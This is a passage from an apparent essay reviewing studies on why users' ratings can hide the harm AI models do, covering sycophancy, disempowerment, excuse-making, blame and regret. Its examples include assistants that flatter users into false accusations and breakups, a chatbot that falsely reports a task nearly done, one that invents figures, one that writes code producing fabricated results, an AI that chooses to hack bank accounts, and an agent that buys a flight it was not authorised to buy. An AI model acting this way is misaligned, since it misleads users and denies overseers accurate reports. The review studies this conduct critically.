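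Joel can compare the two situations because he has known both. If his daughter never learned Polish and says she is missing nothing, she has much less to go on. But Joel's testimony is mainly about himself. Harman criticises people who are reasonably glad about their own lives and infer from this what everyone should choose. The developer would make the same mistake if it used Joel's five-star rating to argue that other people should let the assistant replace one of their skills.

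Kate's case is harder to think about because her happiness is clearly real. She told an assistant that her partner, Leo, went silent for days after an argument. She had also mentioned that his father had just died, but the assistant ignored this and replied that his silence was a sure sign of manipulation and that she should leave him. She left and had a miserable year. Then she met Marcus, whom she loves, and she now calls the advice the best she ever had.

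Harman would say that Kate is right to be glad, but that her gladness is almost no evidence of whether the advice was good, since it comes from her love for Marcus. If she had stayed with Leo, she might well have been glad about that. In *Retrospection*, Setiya (2016) argues that a preference like hers can be rational because people can reasonably respond more strongly to the particular facts that give them reasons than to the bare knowledge that such reasons exist. Kate knows how Marcus sings when he cooks, but she knows only in outline that a life with Leo would have had its own pleasures. So that life can't attract her in the same way, even if it would have been just as good.

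Kate's love for Marcus may commit her to approving of the advice that led her to him. Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, treats regret and affirmation as attitudes to a past that nobody can change, and holds that people who affirm something they love are drawn into affirming whatever had to happen for it to exist. *Can We Intend the Past* objects that this treats looking back as if it were a choice between courses of history. But even if Wallace is right, Kate could affirm the advice and still admit that it was bad, because his view is about what she can bring herself to wish undone, not how well the assistant reasoned.

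Attachment explains only part of Kate's five-star rating. Suppose that before the breakup she would have given one star to losing Leo over a misunderstanding, but three to losing him, being miserable for a year and then finding someone just as good. Two of her four extra stars would then reflect a real recovery and be justified by her earlier standards. The other two would be a rating shift. Her rating also doesn't reflect what happened to Leo, who lost his partner soon after his father's death.

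### What to do with a favourable late rating

Harman's view suggests that an overseer should normally accept the rating but ask for the reason behind it. If Joel says he reads twice as much as he used to, that is evidence that the assistant has served him well. If Kate says she would never have met Marcus, the developer has learned that she is happy, but should still read the transcript to judge the advice.

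Under Howard's approach, the overseer would wait for a comparison before relying on later approval. Suppose 80% of people whom an assistant advised to leave their partners are glad two years later. If 80% of similar people whom it advised to stay are also glad, the ratings give no reason to prefer either kind of advice. If most of the second group regret staying, the ratings give some reason to prefer the advice to leave. The two groups would have to be alike at the start, which is difficult to arrange because nobody should give out relationship advice at random. The ratings would also leave out the partners, so someone would still have to ask how they fared.

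Sen and Nussbaum give the overseer reason to check directly on basic things such as health or the ability to make one's own decisions. If a user can no longer make a decision without the assistant, the developer shouldn't treat the problem as less urgent because the user is content and left a five-star rating.

Barnes and Marsh would urge restraint here. On their view, if users say they value how their lives have turned out, the overseer should record that as true unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Lowering every harmed person's rating to correct for adaptation would be unfair unless the overseer was also willing to ask what satisfied users who seem unharmed have adapted to.

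The choice between Harman's trust and Howard's doubt should probably depend on how the overseer will use the rating. Doubt has little downside when the aim is to improve the assistant, because a developer can check the advice without questioning whether Kate is happy. But using that doubt to decide that Joel has suffered a loss he ought to mind would mean overruling him about his own life, and the developer would need much better evidence than a belief that people adapt.

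## Harm from AI that users do not notice

Joel and Kate know how the assistant changed their lives, so an overseer can at least ask them what they think of the changes. Fran never saw the $3,000 charge that resulted from the advice she was given, so she rated the advice four stars and can't tell an overseer what she thinks of the loss. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people who use AI can easily end up in a similar position.

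Suppose Nadia sees unexplained cash withdrawals from her elderly mother's account and suspects her brother. She gives the dates to an AI assistant, which replies that they match his visits and that he is clearly stealing. She accuses him, he stops speaking to her, and she gives the conversation a thumbs-up. Her mother had in fact withdrawn the money to pay a gardener. Unlike Fran, Nadia knows she has lost something, but she blames her brother and thinks the assistant helped her.

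### False beliefs and regretted messages

Sharma and colleagues searched for cases like Nadia's in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify the transcripts and summarise groups of similar ones. In a check against human judges, more than 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of the human rating, though this is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

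In their terms, a conversation disempowers someone if it leaves them with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next. So the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", which means that a conversation could have such an effect, whether or not it did. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That gives the doctor the potential to disempower the patient, but a good doctor doesn't do so. They looked for three kinds:

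- Reality distortion potential, where the assistant might lead someone to believe something false, as it did with Nadia.
- Value judgement distortion potential, where someone leaves moral questions to the assistant, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential, where someone hands over a personal decision or action, for example by sending a breakup message that the assistant wrote.

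Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The assistant would agree with something the person already suspected, using words like "CONFIRMED", and the person then built on the answer. This was more common than inventing facts, which the assistant seldom did.

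The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720, people seemed to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, or roughly 270, they seemed to have acted against their own values. One group of about fifty people had come to believe in conspiracies, secret surveillance or a romantic interest's hidden feelings. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and the consequences included lost money and legal trouble. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. People who had sent messages drafted by Claude, by contrast, often regretted it immediately.

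Sharma and colleagues studied how people rate such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. So did those in which people had apparently adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when people had apparently acted against their values or taken on a value judgement that wasn't theirs.

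This contrast seems to show that people punish an assistant for harm they recognise and reward it for harm they don't. If so, this is evidence against the idea that people readily excuse AI, at least in the short term. However, part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified cases. One of the main signs they used to decide that someone had acted against their own values was a remark such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who have just written that are unlikely to press thumbs-up. Someone who sent a scripted message, damaged a friendship and then decided it was for the best would probably not have been counted as a case.

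The ratings for false beliefs have the same problem in the opposite direction. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief included saying "you've opened my eyes" and thanking Claude for saving the day, both of which express approval. The low and high ratings are therefore partly to be expected from how the cases were chosen. The above-average ratings of conversations with mere potential are more informative, because the researchers didn't need gratitude or regret to identify those conversations.

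Users also chose whether to rate their conversations, so those who did may differ from those who didn't. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from changes in the assistant and how much from changes in who was rating. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so Nadia's thumbs-up might be for a helpful table of withdrawals rather than for the accusation. We also don't know how she would have rated a more cautious answer.

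Each transcript also covers only one conversation, so it wouldn't show whether Nadia found the gardener's receipts a month later. It is also hard to tell whether the people who kept their false beliefs had really failed to notice anything. Sharma and colleagues think they hadn't recognised the distortion, which is the simplest explanation. But someone who has broken with their family over a theory has a strong motive not to question it. If Nadia has seen the receipts and insists that her brother forged them, she is protecting her belief. A transcript that ends before the receipts turn up can't show whether she would do this or has simply not noticed that her belief is false.

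### Does an assistant have to agree with people to please them?

An experiment can at least deal with the problem that people choose their own conversations. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned each participant to one of four assistants that used the same model with different instructions. The first was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, the second to be mildly sycophantic, and the third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

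Naveed and Fain first tested how often four AI assistants gave the right answer when a simulated user repeatedly pressed them to accept a wrong one. The accuracy-first assistant was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the assistants, and another 198 used one to get comments on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and rated the strongly sycophantic one about as highly as the ordinary one.

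These people weren't necessarily misled, and the low ratings don't show that they prefer wrong answers, because the topics were matters of opinion and the final emails were about equally good whichever assistant had commented on them. But the ratings do show that someone can use an assistant for a whole session, like it, and not know that it would abandon a correct answer under slight pressure. An overseer who chose between the four on ratings alone would reject the most accurate one.

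Whether approval of this kind changes a model depends on how the developer uses it. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and picked the one the reward model scored highest. This produced disempowering answers about as often as taking an answer without any selection. The reward model didn't filter out disempowering answers, but it also didn't show the strong preference for them that the raw thumbs data might suggest.

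### Following an assistant that is always wrong

Nadia's mistake would be less worrying if people gradually learned which assistants to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether they do. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

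The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then adopted its answer.

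| Final question | Feedback | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the person was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the person was confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

The lower half of the table is the stronger evidence because the researchers assigned feedback at random to about 200 students who talked with the assistant. The upper half comes from two experiments that they ran at different times. The final question was also harder to get wrong, since the students were right and 95% confident on average, and the assistant was arguing for a falsehood.

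With feedback, students followed the previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the unhelpful assistant's influence when nobody pointed them out.

Feedback could also make students easier to mislead. Those who had seen the assistant proved right four times were talked out of a correct answer more often (67%) than those who had received no feedback (38%). The assistant's good record led students to trust it, so they followed it when it made its first mistake. They can learn from that mistake only if someone tells them about it.

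Students without feedback often resisted the assistant's false claims. In the first four conversations of this experiment, when the assistant proposed an answer that contradicted their own, they accepted 81% of the true answers but only 48% of the false ones. Yet resisting a false answer did not make them more wary of the assistant the next time. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

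Feedback also affected how people judged the assistant. In the experiments with questions people were unsure about, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation. With feedback, they gave the helpful assistant 4.1 and the unhelpful one 2.5. Without it, the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants without feedback did say that the unhelpful assistant had been wrong somewhat more often, so a developer might learn more by asking about mistakes than about trust. However, this difference did not appear among participants without feedback in the later experiment.

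The participants had no money at stake and completed the study in one sitting. Most real assistants also aren't designed to argue people into false answers. On the other hand, feedback outside the laboratory is rarely so quick and clear. Jones and colleagues point out that it may come late, be hard to interpret, or never come at all. Someone who uses an assistant to write a job application and is then rejected can't tell whether the application was at fault, so the rejection doesn't show them what to correct.

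### Slower work that felt faster

People can misjudge an outcome even when they experienced all of it themselves. For example, in the first half of 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 software developers working on projects they had contributed to for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, typically about two hours long. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

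The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have expected to take about 46 minutes with it, taken about 71, and afterwards estimated 48.

The developers were experts who had recorded their own hours, so they had far better information than Nadia. But they did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Their later estimate was also very close to their forecast, as if they had learned almost nothing from the experience. Some may have wanted to justify their enthusiasm for AI, but we don't need to assume so, and they could hardly have excused a slowdown they didn't know about.

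A second METR experiment suggests that the slowdown has ended (METR, 2026). It began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. Developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes a small slowdown, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than estimated, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. The data therefore left out the people and tasks that benefited most.

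Developers who say that AI speeds them up are thus probably right by now, but it is unclear by how much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median answers were a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

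### The speed-up illusion

Two studies from May 2026 investigate the source of such errors using much smaller tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), one group of Americans predicted how long tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a short thank-you note would take, both alone and with an AI chatbot. Another group did the tasks. The first group predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the easiest tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower.

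Participants were good at predicting their speed without AI. They expected to need 99 seconds, and those who did the tasks alone took 94. But they expected to need 43 seconds with AI, and it took 86. Much of the difference was time spent writing prompts and reading the replies. The groups were mostly different people, so this shows an error in the average prediction rather than in any one person's.

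Experience with AI did not correct the error and made people's judgement slightly worse when the researchers tested this with another 592 people. Some first had to do two tasks with AI, and others had to do them alone. All then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who used AI on these tasks took about seven seconds longer on average.

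Part of this may be inertia, since people often carry on with what they have just been doing, and the researchers measured the effect only minutes later. It also isn't clear whether long experience has the same effect. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of 1,237 people, found that frequent AI users made errors about as large as everyone else's. Experience had not corrected the illusion, but there was no sign that years of use had made it worse.

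The companion study also suggests a reason for the illusion. AI did not make people faster overall, but it made the work feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. People may mistake this ease for speed. In one task, which was to copy the form of a logical argument, they expected AI to save them more than two minutes. They took nearly two minutes longer with it, largely because the chatbot's answer was long and hard to follow.

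Losing ten seconds does little harm, and some people would happily trade the time for less effort, so a five-star rating for making work easier could be accurate. Both studies also used GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer systems may be quicker to use. The studies do show that a person can be right about how something felt but still misjudge what it did. That mistake matters more when it concerns their savings or their brother.

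### How high ratings mislead without any excuses

All of these findings could occur without people changing their standards. As with Fran, Nadia's rating shift is zero, and her rating is wrong only because she lacks information.

This doesn't strictly support the four-premise argument, whose conclusion compares harmed people with others who know the same facts. Nadia's rating is reasonable given what she knows. But unnoticed harm directly supports the larger worry that overseers learn too little from harm because the people harmed give good ratings. A developer who counts thumbs-up will keep the behaviour that misled Nadia. She may also recommend the assistant to her friends, much as grateful patients recommend cancer screening in the popularity paradox.

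How much unnoticed harm and excuses each inflate an assistant's ratings depends on how many people notice the harm. Suppose an assistant harms 100 people, all of whom would give it one star if they knew about the harm and kept to their earlier standards. If 80 never notice and give it four stars, while 20 notice, partly excuse the harm and give it two, the average is 3.6 stars, which is 2.6 too high. Unnoticed harm accounts for 2.4 of those extra stars and excuses for 0.2. If instead 20 people never notice and 80 partly excuse the harm, with the same ratings, the average is 1.4 stars too high, and excuses account for 0.8 of that.

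Nobody knows what proportion of harm from AI goes unnoticed by users. Sharma and colleagues found more than twice as many signs of false beliefs as of actions against people's own values, but they could count only what people revealed before the conversation ended, so their figures don't establish the proportion. Estimating it would require comparing what each person thinks happened with an independent record of the harm, such as the bank's figures in Fran's case or the time logs in METR's trial.

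## What users do once they see that AI has failed them

Suppose Nadia finds the gardener's receipts and realises that her brother took nothing. She might excuse the assistant because it had only a list of dates, blame herself for believing it, regret that she asked, or stop using it. She could also do several of these, such as blaming herself and deleting the app. If she excuses the assistant or blames herself, she will probably rate it higher than it deserves. If she stops using it, she may never rate it again.

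### Reasons to keep using a faulty tool

Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, describe how people keep using AI chatbots they know to be faulty. In 2025 they interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, 35 of whom used chatbots. In their account, a failure makes a student aware of a risk, such as invented sources. The student tries to reduce the risk, perhaps by checking every citation, then finds a reason to accept the risk that remains and carries on until another failure restarts the cycle.

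| Reason for carrying on | Students who gave it (of 36) |
|---|---|
| I use it only where mistakes matter little | 33 |
| It saves time | 29 |
| My work or university demands it | 17 |
| Everyone else uses it | 15 |
| It makes up for having to write in a second language | 9 |

Most of these could simply be good reasons, although Viana and colleagues treat them all as rationalizations. It is sensible, for example, to keep an unreliable tool for work where mistakes do little damage. One student's reasoning looks more like an excuse, because the student said that relying on AI was bad for people in general but that their own reliance was no different from relying on Grammarly, a grammar checker.

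Another student cut back on using a chatbot after it failed them. They had let it write so much statistical code that they forgot how to set up a data frame, a basic table of data. They once spent two hours trying to get the chatbot to do a task, then learned to do it themselves in thirty minutes. Soon afterwards, a graph stayed the same no matter what data went into it, because the chatbot had added a function that generated the results the student was hoping for. The student now goes to ordinary reference sites first and uses the chatbot as a last resort. Their earlier reasons for relying on it were probably not just excuses, since they dropped those reasons when the facts changed.

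Many of the others also became warier. Twenty-five of the 36 trusted AI less, and 22 had stopped using it for at least one kind of task but still used it for others. One stopped using it to find research papers because checking for invented ones took as long as searching by hand.

Viana and colleagues conclude that continued use is often a sign of pressure rather than satisfaction. A student who expects to fall behind without AI may use it every day and still think poorly of it. This is some evidence against the idea that people come to like what they can't escape, since many of these students felt they had little choice and still described the harm freely. However, the interviewers asked about failures and overreliance, so the students had more reason than usual to bring up problems. We also can't tell from the interviews whether the students would have been even harsher if they had felt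 free to stop.

People may excuse themselves more readily than they excuse AI. For *It's OK Because* (2026), Kim, Toyama and colleagues interviewed 20 American undergraduates about using AI to write coursework and counted 23 justifications, many of them thought up afterwards. One student argued that AI didn't need to be credited because it "doesn't have a soul". But these excuses defend the student against a charge of cheating, and a student who uses them could still harshly criticize a chatbot that invents sources.

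### Rhonda and Sal

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, using video diaries and long interviews in their homes and offices. Almost all used a chatbot every day. Many said it had made them more capable, and these users rarely changed their habits after it failed them, even when the failure was serious.

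Rhonda, who owns a small business, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that it had nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed to produce anything, and she had to make the presentation herself. She was angry, but said "it wasn't like I'm not going to use it anymore". She believed that AI had earlier helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Overall, she felt that AI had raised her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

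Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investing advice. It made up an important figure, and he noticed only after a long exchange. When he demanded to know how it would avoid doing this again, it replied with a fire emoji. He laughed about this later and told the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." He was no more cautious than before.

Both of them may simply have weighed the harms and benefits correctly. Suppose a chatbot saves someone two hours a week but once a year causes ten hours of panic before a presentation. They are still 94 hours better off that year, so it would be silly to give it up. They also wouldn't need to pretend that the failure was acceptable. They could give the chatbot five stars overall and one star for the presentation, and both ratings would be right. Rhonda seems to have reasoned much this way, because she never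 said the failed presentation was fine.

If so, a developer that asks Rhonda only whether she is satisfied, or counts her continued use as approval, won't learn that its chatbot promises work it can't deliver.

People may not always weigh AI's benefits against its failures correctly, though. They have to estimate the benefits themselves, and the software developers METR studied thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains people described may be illusory, or may be greater confidence without any new skill. Rhonda also weighs a single failure against everything AI has ever done for her. Leaving the cult may be a good reason for her to feel grateful, but it gives her little reason to trust a chatbot with her next presentation. Another participant, a salesman called Teddy, switched to a rival chatbot as soon as ChatGPT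 got stuck, so he kept the benefits of AI without putting up with the fault.

Sal's remark is harder to interpret because nobody recorded what he thought before the conversation, and only such a record could show what he really expected. He may never have trusted the chatbot and asked it only out of curiosity, as someone might ask an unreliable friend for a stock tip. Or he may have understated his earlier expectations once he saw the result, as Dorothy Martin perhaps did when she said that she hadn't really expected a flying saucer to collect her.

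The researchers also set out to recruit daily users, so anyone who had given up chatbots after a bad experience was unlikely to be in the study, and it's not surprising that failures hadn't driven participants away. Google funded the study, and its authors came from Google and the consultancy Gemic. Google makes one of the chatbots that participants used, so it has an interest in the idea that people care more about feeling capable than about errors. The article still reports participants' fears of becoming dependent and warns that short-term gains may not last. But its sample is small and unrepresentative, as its authors say. Neither failure did lasting damage that we know of, so we can't learn much from Rhonda and Sal about how people respond to losing their savings or a friend.

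### Blaming oneself

Some people blame themselves when AI fails them. Lila, another participant in Beacock and colleagues' study, would get stuck asking a chatbot to revise the same work email over and over. She then scolded herself for wasting time, but still assumed that whatever it wrote was better than anything she could write. The researchers found this pattern mainly among people who already had little confidence in their own judgement.

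In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, some students felt ashamed of relying on AI instead of their own knowledge, and others were frustrated that it could be so confidently wrong. Two students who got stuck turned to AI for even more help, without changing how they used it or filling the gap in their own understanding. The researchers think these feelings left students with less reason to break the habit. This is an interpretation of what a few people said, but it is plausible. Shame would also discourage a student from reporting the problem.

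The type of error also seems to matter. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people read about a chatbot's mistakes and said how willing they would be to use it again. They were more willing after a factual error than after a biased answer or a hallucination. About 12% of their comments on the factual error blamed a human mistake, such as an unclear question, while about 19% of their comments on the biased answer called it a major error. An overseer might therefore hear less about factual errors than about biased answers, even if the factual errors do more harm.

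### Does the human or the AI get the blame?

Two sets of experiments from 2026 seem to give opposite answers to this question. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), about 1,800 people across four studies read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI system. An investigation found the team at fault, in some versions for discriminating against applicants, but didn't establish which member had caused the problem. Participants then used sliders to divide responsibility between the two members.

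In the first study, participants imagined being on the team. Those with a human colleague gave themselves 41 points out of 100 on average, and those with an AI colleague gave themselves 48. In all four studies, the human's share was between 7 and 14 points higher when the other member was an AI, even though nothing in the story suggested that the human was at fault and people usually prefer to blame somebody else.

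In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a story in which someone hacks into bank accounts and customers lose money. They varied who gave the instruction and who chose to hack the accounts. Participants rated the human and the AI separately, each from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
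| A human tells an AI to make money by hacking, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| A human tells an AI to make money, and it decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| An AI tells a human to make money by hacking, and they do | 87 | 57 |
| An AI tells a human to make money, and they decide to hack | 94 | 26 |

When the AI chose the harmful method, people blamed it more than they blamed the human, who had made an innocent request. The gap was larger in an earlier run of the same story with 50 people, at 78 for the AI and 45 for the human. When the human ordered the crime, people put most of the blame on the human.

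Differences in study design help reconcile these results. Nyilasy and colleagues left the cause of the harm unclear, so participants had to rely on general ideas about who is normally in charge. Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly who had done what. The studies also used different scales. A slider between two parties forces people to take blame from one to give it to the other, while separate scales let them blame both heavily or neither.

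Nyilasy and colleagues also made a different comparison, between a human with an AI partner and a human with a human partner. The human could get a larger share of the responsibility with an AI partner than with a human one, and still get less than the AI. In their first study, people with an AI partner put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI. In the other three studies, the human's share was more than half, at between 56 and 65 points.

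Both groups of researchers explain their results by how free the AI seems to be. People think of an AI on a loans team as working within limits that humans have set, so the human looks like the one who could have stepped in. An AI that decides by itself to rob a bank looks much less constrained. But perceived freedom can't be the whole explanation, because it accounted statistically for a little under half of the difference in Nyilasy and colleagues' second study. The hacking experiments also suggest that people hold humans to a higher standard for the same act. A human who chose to hack got 94 points of blame, while an AI that made the same choice got 74.

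These participants judged invented stories, so applying the results to real users takes some guesswork. The usual chatbot exchange most resembles the third row of the table, because the assistant recommends something and a person does it. Ruth sent the cold message to her friend herself, and Alan cashed in his own bond. If people judge themselves as these participants judged the human in the story, both may think they should have known better. They would then mark the assistant down less, even though the loss seemed just as bad to them. Blaming themselves may also be partly fair, since Alan could have checked the charge. But the developer still needs to know the advice was wrong. People may become quicker to blame AI as more of them use AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as give advice.

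Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI to two versions of the story. In one, the company's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. The company got about 78 points of blame. Mentioning the company lowered the blame people gave the user but hardly changed the blame they gave the AI. A complaint form that asks what the developer could have done differently might therefore lead fewer users to blame themselves, though none of the experiments described here tested this.

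### Correcting the wrong decision

When the result of several decisions arrives late, people may sincerely blame the wrong one. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played six rounds of a naval battle game, each lasting up to seven minutes. Every minute, they chose how many of their five aircraft would attack and how many would defend. One AI advised them on attack and another on defence. The final score came at the end of each round.

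The defence adviser recommended sending aircraft immediately and in groups, but players scored higher if they sent them later and a few at a time. After a bad round, many players kept their defence the same and delayed their attacks, even though the timing of attacks had less effect on the score. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong decision, and often the wrong adviser.

The players could make this mistake without any motive to excuse the defence adviser, because they could see that they had lost but not why. Some of them may also have been reacting to the game's difficulty, which changed between rounds, and the researchers inferred whom they blamed mostly from how they played. Still, people have plenty of chances to make the same mistake outside the game. A year after following the assistant's advice, Alan could write an angry letter to the bond provider about the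 exit charge and never think to complain to the assistant's developer. He would judge the loss as harshly as ever, but the developer would learn nothing from it.

### Regret

People who regret using AI at least recognise that something went wrong. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, some users told Claude "it wasn't me" after sending a message it had drafted. How much people regret using AI seems to depend partly on what other people do.

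Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in Britain to imagine that they had just joined a consulting firm (*Would I regret being different?*). In the scenario, they had to write a market report with help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst, and the client was disappointed with the result. Participants then rated how much they would regret their choice on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Where the employee got help | What people at the firm usually do | Average regret |
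|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Ask an analyst | 4.3 |
| AI tool | Use AI | 3.9 |
| Senior analyst | Use AI | 3.3 |
| Senior analyst | Ask an analyst | 3.2 |

People regretted using AI more than asking an analyst, even though the report was equally bad. Some of those who had asked the analyst blamed the analyst when they explained themselves. Kornowicz and colleagues think people find it harder to shift blame onto software, so those who used AI kept more of the blame themselves. This fits the results from the loans teams. It also means strong regret doesn't always produce a complaint about the AI, because someone can think "I should have asked a person" without wondering what was wrong with the tool.

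Regret about using AI was about 0.4 points lower where AI was the normal choice. If this holds outside the experiment, people will regret the same bad result less as AI becomes more common, even though the client is just as unhappy. That would look like people coming to excuse AI, but nobody in this experiment changed their mind, since each person read only one version of the story. In earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu, going against normal practice increased regret more than using an algorithm did, so the size of both effects probably depends on the task.

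*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Pochampally and others in which people often regretted handing a task to an AI agent that went beyond what they had authorised, even if they rated the final result as successful. For instance, someone who asked an agent to find a cheap flight might be upset that it bought one without asking, even at an excellent price. This suggests that people are not generally eager to excuse AI, since a good result would have been an easy excuse.

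### Withdrawal

The idea that people turn against machines that make mistakes is older than chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five forecasting studies with more than 2,300 participants. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business students would do from details in the students' applications. Before that, some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw how each turned out. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus pay.

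In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model forecast better than the humans. Yet people who had seen it work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. The researchers suggest that people lose confidence in a machine more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their example, most drivers forgive themselves for choosing a slow route, but many would stop trusting a satellite navigation system that did the same.

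Users who punish a good system for a few visible errors are doing the opposite of excusing harm, but they can mislead an overseer too. A developer who listens to them may replace the system with a worse one.

In more recent experiments, people also used a generative AI tool less when they saw it make more errors (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026). The researchers had expected it to matter whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks. This affected how well people thought the tool would perform, but had no significant effect on how much they relied on it.

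In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested whether the seriousness and timing of an error affect users' trust in AI. They asked 364 people to imagine that they were either looking for military threats or protecting children on social media. Each person watched an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, either at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

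Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came at the end, compared with 3.35 when the final error was minor. Participants were often willing to forgive an early mistake if everything afterwards went well. One participant said that the system went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Differences between individual groups were significant only in the military version, where participants imagined that a mistake could kill people.

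Freel and colleagues say that many participants rationalized the errors, especially in the social media version, by pointing to the system's overall accuracy or playing down the consequences. But the system was right about 13 of the 14 images, so calling it accurate was fair. The effect of timing is harder to defend, because one serious error in 14 leaves the system equally accurate whenever it occurs. The researchers warn that a company could exploit this by arranging for sessions to end well. A company could also benefit by accident if it surveys users only after a task has succeeded.

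Two differences probably help explain why these experiments seem to contradict the interviews with Rhonda and Sal. The forecasting model did only one thing, so people who doubted its forecasts had no other reason to keep it, whereas Rhonda's chatbot helped her with her work, health and relationships. People in the forecasting studies could also switch to their own judgement without losing anything, while the graduate students thought that giving up AI would put them at a disadvantage.

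Partial withdrawal can mislead an overseer even when nobody stops using the AI altogether or excuses its failures. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to summarise articles and to find sources equally often, and gives it five stars for every summary and one star for every search. Their average rating is three. If they stop asking for sources, the average of their new ratings rises to five, although the chatbot is no better and they still think it is terrible at finding sources. The interviews with graduate students suggest that partial withdrawal may be a common response to failure.

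### Complaints and lawsuits

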